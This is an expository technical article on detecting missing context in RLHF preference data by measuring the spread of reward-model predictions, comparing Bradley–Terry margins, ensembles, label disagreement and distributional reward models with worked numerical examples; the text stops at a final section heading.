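# Using the spread of learned reward models to find missing context in preference data

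## Hidden context and why it leaves a spread

A reward model is a machine-learning model that scores responses from an AI system. Developers train it on preference pairs, each consisting of two responses to the same prompt and a label from a human annotator marking the better one. After training on many pairs, the reward model can score responses that nobody has judged, and developers then train a chatbot to produce responses with high scores. Companies have used this procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), on chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude.

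An annotator's choice often depends on hidden context, which is anything that affects the choice without being an input to the reward model, such as the instructions she worked under, her own values, or what she took the user to mean. Where hidden context matters, annotators give conflicting labels to what looks like the same question in the recorded data. The value of a response then varies in ways the recorded inputs cannot explain. This variation, or spread, may be a clue that an input is missing.

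### From preference pairs to scores

Most reward models rest on the Bradley–Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons that dates from 1952. It assumes that each response *a* to a given prompt has a score r(a), and that the chance of an annotator preferring *a* to *b* depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(a preferred to b) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(a) − r(b))))

Equal scores give a 50% chance. A lead of 1 gives 73%, a lead of 2 gives 88%, and a lead of 3 gives 95%.

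Training adjusts the scores to make the observed labels as probable as possible. It does this by minimising the sum of penalties over all preference pairs, where each penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to the annotator's choice. The penalty is 0.13 if the preferred response scores 2 points higher than the other, and 2.13 if it scores 2 points lower. Only differences between scores enter the formula, so adding a constant to every score changes nothing, as Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) note in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*

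The formula allows for chance but not for different kinds of annotator. Suppose that 80% of the labels on a pair favour *a*. The best fit gives *a* a lead of 1.39, the natural logarithm of 4. The fit is the same whether every annotator, if asked repeatedly, would choose *a* four times out of five, or four-fifths of the annotators always choose *a* and the others always choose *b*. The Bradley–Terry model assumes the first case. According to a statistical review, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), the model assumes that all annotators share one preference mechanism, while real data sets pool people who differ in expertise, attention, values and consistency.

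### What the reward model does not receive

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) formally defines hidden context. It writes the utility of a response, meaning how good the person choosing considers it, as u(a, z), where *a* is everything the reward model receives (for a chatbot, the prompt and the response) and *z* is everything else that affects the choice. Given *z*, the annotator picks the response with the higher utility, or picks either with equal probability if the two are equal. The data set does not record *z*, so training can use only the share of choices for *a* over another input, *b*, averaged over the values *z* happened to take.

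Siththaranjan and colleagues list four sources of hidden context, including these three. One is a variable that the annotator can observe but the reward model cannot, such as the day of the week or the month of the year. Another is a mixture of objectives. HH-RLHF, a public data set from the AI company Anthropic, contains one set of comparisons that annotators made for helpfulness and another that they made for harmlessness. Once a developer pools the two sets, the objective behind each label becomes hidden context. A third source is differences between annotators, because developers usually pool the labels without saying who gave them.

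The remaining source is irrational or noisy choice. An annotator may have a settled utility for each response and still add a random error each time she judges, and in the formalism that error is part of *z*. Other annotators may not have settled utilities. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) describes a range from stable preferences, through weak ones partly shaped by the task, to answers from people who had no preference at all. The definition of *z* covers all of these, including influences that nobody could write down as an input.

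Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a company with a chatbot that helps high-school students apply to college. The company asks users whether they want to see information about the Pell Grant, an aid programme for low-income students. Most users come from high-income families and would rather read something else, so training teaches the chatbot to mention the grant less. The majority benefit slightly, but students who needed to know about the grant to see how they could afford college are much worse off.

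The example suggests that 80% of users are high-income but gives no utilities, so this illustration assumes that including the grant information, compared with leaving it out, is worth +10 to a low-income student and −1 to a high-income student. The expected utility of including it is then 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = +1.2. But when users compare the two responses, 80% prefer the one without the information, so a Bradley–Terry model scores the response with it 1.39 lower.

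The votes don't depend on the size of the gain. They would be the same if the low-income students gained 1,000 or only 2, although with a gain of 2 the expected utility would be −0.4 and the company would do better to leave the information out. If users reported their utilities as numbers, an ordinary least-squares regression would recover the expected utility. But comparisons record which response a person prefers, not by how much. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no deterministic algorithm that receives only comparisons, however many, can rank responses by expected utility in every case.

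### The ranking that training produces

Standard reward model training ranks responses by their Borda count, a term from voting theory. Here, a response's Borda count is the average probability that an annotator prefers it to another response drawn at random. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that one response gets a higher learned score than another exactly when it has the higher Borda count. Their theorem assumes unlimited data, pairs drawn uniformly at random, and a model that can give each response any score, and real training meets none of these conditions exactly.

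Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) restate the theorem for a single prompt and give a short proof in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*. When the total penalty is at its lowest, no small change to any one score can reduce it. For the Bradley–Terry penalty, this means that the model's predicted win rate for each response, averaged over its rivals, must equal the win rate the annotators gave it. A higher score always brings a higher predicted win rate, so the scores rank the responses by average win rate, which is the Borda order.

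The appendix to *Distributional Preference Learning* illustrates the consequences with three responses. Response A is worth 10 in 60% of contexts and 0 in the others. B is worth 3 in 90% of contexts and 1 in the others. C is always worth 2.

| Response | Expected utility | Wins against the other two | Average win rate | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 60% against B, 60% against C | 60% | 1.03 |
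| B | 2.8 | 40% against A, 90% against C | 65% | 1.17 |
| C | 2 | 40% against A, 10% against B | 25% | 0 |

A has the highest expected utility by a wide margin, and a majority prefers it to each of the others. Training still ranks B first because B beats C so heavily. The scores in the last column are the best Bradley–Terry fit to these percentages when every pair occurs equally often, with C set to zero. They predict that 46% of annotators prefer A to B, but 60% do.

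No other scores would remove the error. Under the Bradley–Terry model, odds multiply, so if A beats B by 1.5 to 1 and B beats C by 9 to 1, then A must beat C by 13.5 to 1, but the real odds are 1.5 to 1. Pukdee and colleagues show that in such a case, training settles on the scores whose predicted choice probabilities are closest to the observed ones in Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another.

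Voting theorists have long known that Borda count can fail to choose an option that beats every other head-to-head, and *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists this among the failures that RLHF inherits from it. Halpern and colleagues describe the rule as favouring breadth of acceptability over depth of support, so a compromise response ranks higher and a divisive one lower. Some developers replace the labels on each pair with the majority's choice before training, which changes the rule to Copeland's, where responses are ranked by how many majority contests they win. A would then come first, but the size of each majority would be lost.

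Hidden context does not always distort the ranking. Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that if it shifts each response's utility independently, by amounts that follow the same distribution, then under mild conditions training still ranks the responses by expected utility. Hidden context can distort the ranking when it matters more for some responses than for others. For example, including the Pell Grant information is worth very different amounts to different students, while leaving it out is worth the same to everyone.

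### Variation that more data does not remove

The score of a response can be uncertain for two reasons, and the difference matters when looking for hidden context. The uncertainty is epistemic if the training data has too few comparisons to estimate the score precisely. It is aleatoric if the judgements themselves vary from one occasion to the next and would keep varying however many were collected.

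Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, compare a coin toss with the question of whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. Someone who speaks no Swahili is equally unsure of both answers, but a dictionary settles the meaning of the word and nothing comparable settles the toss. In the Pell Grant example, ten labels could easily come out six to four or ten to none, leaving the company with a poor idea of what its users prefer. Ten thousand labels would put the estimated split very close to 80–20 but would not reduce the split itself.

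But income explains that split completely, so it is odd to call the variation random. Hüllermeier and Waegeman address this by treating the distinction between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty as relative to the model's inputs. They draw two classes of data points that overlap when plotted along a single feature, so even a perfect model can only give probabilities where they overlap. Adding a second feature separates the classes, and the uncertainty can disappear. The same variation can therefore be aleatoric for a model with one input but not for a model with two. However, a model with more inputs is harder to fit and needs more data, so epistemic uncertainty tends to rise.

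*JUCAL* (2026), a paper on calibrating the two kinds of uncertainty together, recommends collecting more samples to reduce epistemic uncertainty and measuring more features of each sample to reduce aleatoric uncertainty. Measuring more features reduces aleatoric uncertainty on average, but can increase it in a particular case. For example, a model may predict from a few features that a property has almost no chance of selling. Learning that the property is a Park Avenue penthouse may move that chance towards one half, which makes the outcome harder to predict.

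In *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, Young (2026) argues against the common definition of epistemic uncertainty as whatever more training data removes. In Young's counterexample, every training point comes from one region of the input space, where the labels are fair coin flips, while a hidden bit determines the labels in a second region. One label from the second region would reveal the bit, but no number of further points from the first would. On this account, whether an uncertainty is reducible depends on which kind of data one is allowed to collect.

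This is also a useful way to think about preference data. Collecting another million comparisons in the same format would not change the Pell Grant split, but recording each user's income would explain it.

### Splitting the variance

The law of total variance turns this into arithmetic. For a fixed response *a*, with u as shorthand for u(a, z):

Var(u) = E[Var(u | z)] + Var(E[u | z])

The first term on the right is the variance that remains within each context, averaged over contexts. The second is the variance between the contexts' averages. The formula is useful only if *z* stands for the part of the hidden context that one could record, such as the labelling objective or the annotator's income. All the remaining influences then produce the variance within each context.

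*RewardUQ* (2026), a framework for comparing reward models that estimate their own uncertainty, uses the same law to separate epistemic from aleatoric variance, with the reward model's parameters in place of *z*. The epistemic part is how much the predictions of plausible models differ, and the aleatoric part is the variance within each model, averaged across models. Enough data of the right kind shrinks the epistemic part. Hidden context belongs to the aleatoric part, which the law can divide again by context.

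For example, annotators might judge half of the pairs in a data set for helpfulness and half for harmlessness. A response that fully and clearly answers a dangerous question might score an average of +2 for helpfulness and −2 for harmlessness, with a variance of 1 around each average because annotators with the same objective still differ somewhat. The overall average is 0 and each objective's average is 2 away from it, so the variance between objectives is 2² = 4, and the total variance is 4 + 1 = 5. Giving the model the objective behind each label explains the variance of 4 between objectives and leaves only the variance of 1 within them.

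A dull response, by comparison, scores 0 on average under both objectives, also with a variance of 1 under each. Its overall average is 0 as well, but its total variance is only 1 because its average doesn't depend on the objective. If annotators compare the two responses directly, with half using each objective, they split evenly. The Bradley–Terry formula then gives both responses the same score, which hides the difference between total variances of 5 and 1. *RewardUQ* explains that the formula treats the reward as a fixed number, so all the randomness comes from the annotator's choice. A distributional reward model can represent the missing variance because it outputs a distribution of scores for each response. That distribution may not shrink to a single value even with unlimited data, since its spread reflects differences in *z* rather than a shortage of comparisons.

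To find missing context, an investigator works backwards from a response whose scores have a variance of 5, without knowing that two objectives lie behind it, and looks for an input that would reduce the variance to 1. In *Preference Learning in Alignment*, a talk on the work with Siththaranjan and Laidlaw, Hadfield-Menell (2023) likewise advised looking more carefully at the data where the variance is high and trying to represent more of the hidden context.

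## Choosing which spread to measure

Hadfield-Menell's advice to look harder at data with high variance doesn't specify which variance to compute. An investigator can choose from four quantities. The reward margin is the gap between the scores that an ordinary reward model gives the two responses in a pair. Ensemble spread is how much the scores from several separately trained reward models differ on one response. Predicted spread is the variance or standard deviation of the distribution that a distributional reward model outputs for a response. Label disagreement is the split among annotators who judged the same pair.

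Only predicted spread is meant to show how much hidden context affects a particular response. Ensemble spread mostly reflects a shortage of data. A small margin may mean that annotators disagree strongly or that they hardly prefer either response. Label disagreement can be measured only where several people judged the same pair.

### What the reward margin hides

Every reward model already produces the margin, so using it takes no extra work. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a margin near zero means a predicted preference near 50%, so a developer might treat pairs with small margins as the disputed ones. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses this rule as a baseline.

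Suppose annotators' scores for response *a* are normally distributed with mean 1 and standard deviation 2, while their scores for *b* are normally distributed with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.5. If we draw a score for each independently, the difference has mean 0.5 and variance 2² + 0.5² = 4.25, so its standard deviation is 2.06. The chance that *a* scores higher is Φ(0.5 / 2.06) = Φ(0.24) ≈ 0.60, where Φ(x) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below x.

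If we replace *a* with a response *c* whose scores have mean 0.67 and standard deviation 0.5, then *c*'s score minus *b*'s has mean 0.17 and standard deviation 0.71, and the chance that *c* scores higher is again about 0.60. Most annotators find *c* and *b* similar, but many find *a* far better than *b* and many others find it far worse. A Bradley–Terry model fits both pairs with the same margin of about 0.4, so it cannot distinguish a pair that most annotators find similar from one that divides them.

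*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) shows that the Bradley–Terry model is a special case of a distributional model where every response's score follows a Gumbel distribution (a lopsided bell curve) with a fixed shape. The Bradley–Terry model therefore gives every response the same spread and learns only where to centre each distribution.

With real data, the margin may not even be small on pairs where annotators disagree. Zhang and colleagues found that standard reward models favoured one response about as decisively on those pairs as on pairs where annotators agreed.

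### Why ensemble spread should shrink

To build an ensemble, a developer trains several reward models from different random starting points, sometimes also giving each a different resample of the data. If K models give a response the scores r₁ to r_K, with mean r̄, the ensemble spread is their standard deviation:

√( Σ (r_k − r̄)² / (K − 1) )

*RewardUQ* describes ensembles as the most common way to estimate uncertainty in reward models. Training an ensemble of full models takes a lot of compute, so developers often train only several small scoring networks on top of one shared language model.

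Only differences between scores affect predictions, so two models could agree on every comparison even if one scored every response 5 points higher. Their ensemble spread would still be 3.5 on every response. To prevent this, *RewardUQ* adds a training penalty that pushes the sum of the two scores in each pair towards zero.

With the offsets removed, more data should make the members agree. In the Pell Grant example, the 80–20 split gave a lead of 1.39. If a model estimates that lead from n independent labels, the estimate's standard error is about 1/√(n × 0.8 × 0.2), which is 0.25 for 100 labels and 0.025 for 10,000. Models trained on separate samples of 10,000 labels would therefore nearly agree on the lead, even though a fifth of the users would still want the other response.

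*RewardUQ* evaluates a simplified version of a Bayesian method whose uncertainty estimates cannot respond to disagreement. The method represents each response by a list of features, z, computed by a language model, and gives the uncertainty of the response's score as √(zᵀH⁻¹z). The matrix H starts as a constant and grows with each training comparison by an amount that depends on the difference between the two responses' features, so more comparisons can only lower the uncertainty or leave it unchanged. In this version, H depends on which responses the annotators compared and not on which they preferred, so reversing half of the labels would not change any of the uncertainty estimates.

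In practice, ensemble spread is an imperfect measure of a shortage of data. *RewardUQ* keeps the ensemble members diverse by penalising each one for moving away from its own random starting point. The data-fitting term in its training loss is an average over comparisons, so it does not grow with the data set. A penalty of fixed strength would therefore leave some spread even with unlimited data, and a developer who wants the spread to measure a shortage of data should weaken the penalty as data accumulates. All the members can also make the same mistake, so a low spread does not prove that a score is correct.

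Ensembles can still help find hidden context. If several distributional reward models predict different spreads for the same response, the investigator has too little data to rely on their estimates.

### Counting the annotators' votes

Label disagreement is the most direct evidence, but a few labels per pair measure it badly. *Judging with Confidence* (Li, Li et al., 2025) estimates the share of a population that prefers one response by averaging m labels, and the variance of this estimate is proportional to 1/m. For an evenly split population, the standard error is 25 percentage points with four labels and 5 points with a hundred. Four annotators will all agree on one in eight pairs that divide the population evenly, and will split two against two on 15% of pairs that divide it 80–20.

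Training a model to predict the split lets it combine evidence from similar pairs. Li and colleagues compared two ways to allocate 50,000 labels: one label on each of 50,000 pairs, or ten labels on each of 5,000. The single labels gave better predictions, with a mean squared error of 0.076 against 0.097 for one of the two language models they trained. However, they used reinforcement learning for the single labels and supervised training for the groups of ten, so the training method may also have affected the results. An AI model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, produced the labels by playing randomly chosen personas, and human annotators may vary in other ways.

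Like the reward margin, even a perfect prediction of the split can't separate the two cases, because it would be 60% for both *a* against *b* and *c* against *b*. To separate them, a model needs to attach a spread to each response.

### A distribution for every response

Distributional preference learning (DPL), which Siththaranjan and colleagues introduced, does this in two ways. The mean-and-variance version outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for each response. It assumes that an annotator's choice amounts to drawing one utility from each response's normal distribution, independently, and picking the response with the higher draw. As in the calculation for *a* and *b*, the difference between the draws is normal with mean μa − μb and variance σa² + σb². When an annotator prefers *a*, the training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the difference is positive:

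−log Φ( (μa − μb) / √(σa² + σb²) )

If annotators disagree about a pair of responses, training can fit the disagreement by moving the two means closer together or by increasing one or both standard deviations. Determining which fit is right requires comparisons with other responses, and not every data set contains enough information for this.

The categorical version does not assume a normal distribution. The developer fixes n evenly spaced utility values, u₁ to u_n, and for each response the model outputs a probability p for each value. The loss when an annotator prefers *a* is

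−log Σᵢ Σⱼ p(uᵢ | a) p(uⱼ | b) w(i, j)

where w is 1 if uᵢ is greater than uⱼ, ½ if they are equal and 0 otherwise. The double sum goes through every combination of values for the two responses and adds up the probability of those in which *a* wins, counting a tie as half a win.

Suppose there are five possible values, from 1 to 5, and one response always has the value 3. A second response that also always has the value 3 ties with the first, so the predicted preference is 50%. A third response with a 50% chance of 1 and a 50% chance of 5 also has a predicted preference of 50% against the first. The loss is the same in both cases, but the output distributions are different.

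DPL needs only ordinary preference pairs and one reward model with a few extra outputs, but its estimate of the spread may be poor when there is little data.

### Learning from ties and strong preferences

Many data sets record more than which response won. In MultiPref, four annotators judged each pair and could call it a tie or say whether their favourite was slightly or significantly better. Instead of reducing these labels to the majority's choice, Zhang and colleagues train on every annotator's label. Their model also outputs a mean and a variance for each response, and it divides the possible differences between two draws into ranges:

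- Between −0.5 and 0.5, the annotator calls the pair a tie.
- From 0.5 to 1.5 in either direction, the annotator slightly prefers the response with the higher draw.
- At 1.5 or more in either direction, the annotator significantly prefers it.

The area under the normal curve within each range gives the predicted share of each label. Applied to the earlier example, these ranges separate the two pairs that a Bradley–Terry model could not:

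| Predicted label | *a* against *b* | *c* against *b* |
|---|---|---|
| First response significantly better | 31% | 3% |
| First response slightly better | 19% | 29% |
| Tie | 19% | 51% |
| *b* slightly better | 15% | 16% |
| *b* significantly better | 17% | 1% |

Training minimises the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the observed and predicted shares. If two annotators significantly prefer the first response, one slightly prefers it and one significantly prefers *b*, the divergence is 0.41 for the distributions of *a* and *b* but 2.20 for those of *c* and *b*. Training would therefore move the model towards the wide distribution. DPL's loss would be the same for both pairs because it would use only the three-to-one vote.

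The model has one further term because annotators' scores for two responses are not always independent. Two similar responses might both explain how to pick a lock. An annotator who dislikes the first will probably dislike the second, so most annotators may call the pair a tie even though each response is divisive. Zhang and colleagues therefore allow a correlation ρ between the two scores, which changes the variance of the difference to

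σA² + σB² − 2ρσAσB

They set ρ, the correlation between the two responses' rewards, to the share of annotators who called the pair a tie, multiplied by a tuned constant between 0 and 1. If both rewards have the same mean and a standard deviation of 2, the chance of a tie rises from 14% when they are independent to 42% when their correlation is 0.9. The model can then predict more ties without shrinking either response's spread. The correlation depends on the labels, so they use it only in training.

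### Ratings, and why two peaks tell more than a variance

When annotators rate each response separately, a model can learn the distribution of ratings directly. Zhang and colleagues do this with HelpSteer2, a data set in which three to five annotators rated each response's helpfulness on a five-point scale. They train a classifier to output a probability for each of the five ratings, again using a Kullback–Leibler loss to match the annotators' ratings.

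The ordinal model in *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* produces a similar output from preference pairs alone. It gives a language model a response to rate, reads off the probability that the next token is each digit from 1 to 9, and rescales the nine probabilities to add up to 1. This requires no new network parameters. Training maximises the probability that the preferred response has the strictly higher rating:

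Σₛ p(s | preferred) × P(rating of the other response < s)

The ordinal loss gives no credit for a tie, whereas DPL counts it as half a win. As a result, the ordinal loss can create spread where annotators are merely indifferent. Suppose that annotators consider two responses equal and their choices split evenly. Categorical DPL can put all the probability for both responses on 5 and correctly predict 50%. Under the ordinal loss, the same distributions would give each response no chance of winning, and the penalty would be infinite. The model does better with distributions that never tie, such as 5 for one response and an even split between 4 and 6 for the other.

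*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* proposes the variance of this output as a measure of ambiguity and suggests that several peaks can represent disagreement among annotators. Its main experiments measure accuracy and calibration but don't check whether the variance or the peaks correspond to actual disagreement.

There is still good reason to look at peaks. Suppose one response has a 50% chance of a rating of 3 and a 50% chance of a rating of 7, which gives a mean of 5 and a variance of 4. Another response has the same mean and variance but a single peak at 5, with probabilities for the ratings 1 to 9 of 4%, 8%, 12%, 16%, 20%, 16%, 12%, 8% and 4%. For the first response, the investigator should look for something that divides annotators into two groups, such as two sets of instructions, and already has an estimate of how each group rates the response. The second distribution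 suggests many small influences or a gradual one. A mean-and-variance model would describe both responses identically and would put its highest density at 5, a rating that nobody gave the first response.

Two groups can produce a score distribution with a single peak. If the groups are equally large and each group's scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, the combined distribution has two peaks only when the group averages are more than 2 apart.

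In *Diffusion Reward Models*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) designed their model to represent distributions with any number of peaks. A diffusion model learns to turn random noise into samples from a distribution. In training, a developer adds a known amount of noise to an annotator's rating, and a small network learns to predict that noise from the noisy rating and a language model's representation of the prompt and response. To score a new response, the network starts with pure noise and removes it in ten steps to produce one possible reward. Repeating this 32 times produces 32 possible rewards, and their histogram shows the shape of the distribution. Each step runs the small network twice, so scoring one response takes 640 runs of the small network but only one run of the large language model.

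Wang and colleagues criticise DPL for allowing only one peak, which is true of its mean-and-variance version but not of its categorical version. They report that helpfulness ratings form separate clusters for 28% of HelpSteer2 responses. This figure probably overstates how often opinion is truly divided, since even three ratings of 1, 3 and 3 leave a gap.

Their model's output had several peaks for 38% of the responses whose ratings differed by at most one point, and for 63% of those that received both low and high ratings. Outputs with several peaks are therefore more common when annotators disagree, but they also appear often when annotators nearly agree.

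These results come from the version trained on ratings. For data with only preference pairs, Wang and colleagues set the target reward to +0.5 for every preferred response and −0.5 for every rejected one. A response that wins half of its comparisons then gets both targets equally often, whether it is divisive or just average, so two peaks are weaker evidence of hidden context here than in the ratings version.

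### Turning a distribution into a flag

An investigator needs a number for ranking responses or pairs to inspect. Siththaranjan and colleagues use the variance of each response's predicted distribution and expect missing information to matter most where this variance is high.

For pairs, Zhang and colleagues combine the means and standard deviations:

|μA − μB| − λ(σA + σB)

A low score marks a pair as likely to diverge. They tune the weight λ on 500 examples, so the score requires some pairs that several annotators have judged. With λ = 0, the score is the gap between the means, and the nearly equal pair *c* and *b* ranks as more likely to diverge than *a* and *b*. With λ = 1, *a* and *b* score −2.0 and *c* and *b* score −0.83, so *a* and *b*, the divisive pair, rank first. The order changes at a λ of about 0.22.

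Because the score ignores the correlation between responses, it can flag a pair of similar, divisive responses that annotators would call a tie. This is a false alarm for someone looking for diverging pairs, but it may help someone looking for hidden context, since each response would divide annotators when compared with a different response.

For their five-level classifier, Zhang and colleagues multiply the predicted probabilities of the lowest and highest ratings. The product is largest, at 0.25, when half of the annotators give a 1 and the other half a 5. It is 0.04 if all five ratings are equally likely. It is zero if everyone gives a 3, but also if half give a 2 and half a 4, so it misses moderate disagreement. To rank prompts instead of responses, they average the product over the responses of five language models to the same prompt.

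For a whole data set, Siththaranjan and colleagues define the explained share, r², as

r² = Var[μ(a)] / (Var[μ(a)] + E[σ²(a)])

where *a* is a response drawn uniformly at random, μ(a) is the mean of its predicted distribution and σ²(a) is the variance. The numerator is how much the means differ between responses, and the second term in the denominator is the average predicted variance. The remaining share, 1 − r², is the part that they attribute to hidden context.

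If the means have a variance of 4 and the average predicted variance is 1, r² is 0.8. A second data set might have the same average predicted variance but responses of more similar quality, so that the means have a variance of only 0.25 and r² is 0.2. Hidden context moves the scores by the same amount in both data sets, so a low r² may mean only that the responses are similar in quality. The model's design also affects r². On Anthropic's helpfulness comparisons, the mean-and-variance version of DPL gave an r² of 0.89 and the categorical version gave 0.63, so an investigator should compare data sets using the same version.

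### Whether the reward itself varies

All these distributional designs assume that a response's reward can vary. *RewardUQ* instead keeps the fixed reward of the Bradley–Terry formula, so all aleatoric uncertainty is in the label and the reward model has only epistemic uncertainty.

*RewardUQ* also describes the alternative, which draws each response's reward from a normal distribution with its own variance and applies the Bradley–Terry formula to the drawn rewards. This is equivalent to adding normal noise to the margin, whose variance is the sum of the two responses' variances. As the noise grows, the predicted preference approaches 50% whatever the margin.

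A 60% preference within a single pair could come from a small margin between fixed rewards or a larger margin between noisy ones, so both assumptions can fit it. The two assumptions differ across pairs. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the randomness of a label depends only on the margin, so two responses with the same score must be equally divisive.

Fixed rewards suit the uses that *RewardUQ* discusses, such as choosing which comparisons to label next. A developer with a limited budget should label pairs for which the model lacks data, since more labels on a pair that will always divide annotators would improve the model little. But a search for hidden context needs a model in which the reward can vary, because otherwise the effects of that context cannot be separated from the margin between the two rewards. *RewardUQ* compares ensembles and Bayesian methods but leaves mean-and-variance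 models out of its experiments, so its results do not show which distributional design to use.

The choice of distributional design depends mainly on the labels available:

| Measure | Cost | Data needed | What it can flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward margin | None beyond an ordinary reward model | Preference pairs | Pairs with a predicted preference near 50%, whether nearly equal or divisive |
| Ensemble spread | Several models, or several small networks on a shared one | Preference pairs | Responses for which the model has too little data |
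| Label disagreement | Several annotators for every pair | Repeated labels on the same pairs | Splits on those pairs, with large errors if labels are few |
| Mean-and-variance DPL | One model with an extra output | Preference pairs | Responses with a wide spread, but not separate peaks |
| Categorical DPL | One model with an output for each utility value | Preference pairs | Responses with a wide spread or several peaks |
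| Mean-and-variance model of Zhang and colleagues | One model with an extra output | Labels from several annotators, including ties and strength of preference | Diverging pairs and divisive responses |
| Five-level classifier of Zhang and colleagues | One model with five outputs | Several ratings of each response | Responses likely to receive both the lowest and highest ratings |
| Ordinal model | One language model with no new parameters | Preference pairs | Wide or many-peaked ratings, though indifference can also create spread |
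| Diffusion reward model | 640 runs of a small network per response | Ratings, or preference pairs with constructed targets | Several peaks, more reliably when trained on ratings |

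## Collecting data from which the spread can be read

A distributional reward model outputs a spread for every response, even when many different spreads would fit the training data, as is usually the case with ordinary preference data. Different sets of means and spreads can predict exactly the same choices, and a single vote on a pair looks the same whether the annotator has a firm view, wavers or has no preference. A developer can't solve either problem by collecting more votes of the same kind, but can solve both by collecting other kinds of label.

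### Changes that leave every choice the same

Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, start from the mean-and-variance model, which predicts the preference between *a* and *b* from the ratio (μa − μb) / √(σa² + σb²). They point out that adding a constant to every mean doesn't change this ratio, because the constant cancels in the subtraction. Multiplying every mean and standard deviation by the same positive number doesn't change it either, because that number cancels in the division. For example, a model with means of 1 and 0.5 and standard deviations of 2 and 0.5 predicts the same 60% preference as a model with means of 10 and 5 and standard deviations of 20 and 5.

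This does little harm if one shift and one scale apply to the whole data set. If every spread grows tenfold, the responses keep their order, so an investigator would still inspect the same ones first. The explained share r² doesn't change either, because both of its terms grow a hundredfold. But two models trained on the same data can end up with different scales. To check whether several distributional models agree about a response, an investigator should first put the models' spreads on a common scale, for example by dividing each model's spreads by their average.

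The categorical version of DPL has a related weakness, because its loss depends on which of two values is higher and not on how far apart they are. In the earlier example, a response split evenly between 1 and 5 won half of its comparisons with a response that always has the value 3. A response split evenly between 2 and 4 would also win half, although its variance is 1 instead of 4. Comparing both with a response that always has the value 4 would distinguish them, since the response split between 1 and 5 would win half the time and the other could at best tie.

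### A separate scale for every prompt

Fang and colleagues state their result for constants shared by all responses, but a more damaging version follows from the same formula. In most preference data, annotators compare only responses to the same prompt, so each prompt can have its own shift and scale. For a prompt *x*, we can replace every mean μ with c(x)μ + d(x) and every standard deviation σ with c(x)σ, where c(x) is any positive number and d(x) is any number. All the choice probabilities within *x* stay the same.

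For example, one prompt might ask for a summary of a news article and another for advice about reporting a colleague. Annotators compare two responses to each prompt, and in both cases 76% prefer the first. Reward distributions with means of 1 and 0 and standard deviations of 1 fit this split, and so do distributions with means of 5 and 0 and standard deviations of 5. A model could use the small numbers for the summary and the large ones for the advice, or the reverse, and the training loss would be the same, so we can't tell from the likelihood alone which prompt is divisive.

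Adding a different constant to each prompt's means also changes the explained share, r². If the means have a variance of 1 within each prompt and the average predicted variance is 1, r² is 0.5. If the model then adds constants with a variance of 8 between prompts, the total variance of the means rises to 9 and r² rises to 0.9, though no predicted choice changes. An investigator can avoid this by calculating r² within each prompt and averaging the results, because the constants then cancel and any change of scale multiplies both variances equally.

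A trained network still outputs definite spreads because it uses the same weights for every prompt. If it represents two prompts in a similar way, it can't easily give them very different scales, so evidence about one affects the other. For example, refusals might win about half of their comparisons across thousands of similar prompts, against both good and bad responses, and the network could fit this by giving refusals a wide spread. For prompts with little in common, the relative scale depends on the network's design, its random starting point and the training settings. Retraining from a new starting point is a useful check, but models with the same design can end up with the same arbitrary scale.

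### How many responses to compare

Collecting more responses per prompt would at least show which of them are the most divisive for that prompt. A prompt with k responses has k means and k standard deviations. Because the shift and scale are free, two of these can be fixed, which leaves 2k − 2 unknowns. If annotators compare every response with every other, they produce k(k − 1)/2 preference percentages.

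| Responses to one prompt | Percentages | Unknowns |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 |
| 4 | 6 | 6 |
| 5 | 10 | 8 |
| 8 | 28 | 14 |

At least four responses are needed before the percentages can match the number of unknowns. With three, even perfect percentages leave the answer open. If annotators prefer A to B 69% of the time, B to C 69% of the time and A to C 84% of the time, all of these solutions fit exactly, apart from rounding:

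| Response | Equal spreads | A most divisive | C most divisive |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | mean 1, variance 0.50 | mean 1, variance 0.80 | mean 1, variance 0.20 |
| B | mean 0.50, variance 0.50 | mean 0.425, variance 0.52 | mean 0.575, variance 0.52 |
| C | mean 0, variance 0.50 | mean 0, variance 0.20 | mean 0, variance 0.80 |

A fourth response adds two unknowns but three percentages, which removes the remaining freedom in the unknown values. Four responses are the minimum, and they may not be enough. A wide spread can be detected because it pulls a response's win rates towards 50%. Against a rival with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, a response with a mean of 0 wins 24% of the time if its own standard deviation is 1, and 38% if it is 3. But if all the responses have the same mean, every win rate is 50% whatever the spreads, and adding more responses with that mean does not help.

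Few data sets meet the minimum. Of the four that Fang and colleagues use, HelpSteer2, HelpSteer3 and MultiPref have two responses per example. PersonalLLM has about eight responses per prompt, but its votes come from ten reward models, so any spread would reflect disagreement among those models.

Labels that record the strength of a preference reduce the requirement. The model of Zhang and colleagues has fixed cut-offs for "tie", "slightly better" and "significantly better", so multiplying all the means and standard deviations by ten would change the predicted share of ties. The labels on a pair then determine both the difference between the means and the sum of the variances. For responses *a*, *b* and *c* from the previous section, the variances sum to 4.25 for *a* and *b*, 4.25 for *a* and *c*, and 0.5 for *b* and *c*, so the variance of *a* is (4.25 + 4.25 − 0.5) / 2 = 4.

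Three responses are the minimum here, because with only two you can't tell from the sum of 4.25 which response is divisive. The calculation assumes that annotators' scores for the responses are independent and that "slightly better" means the same amount on every prompt.

### What an even split can mean

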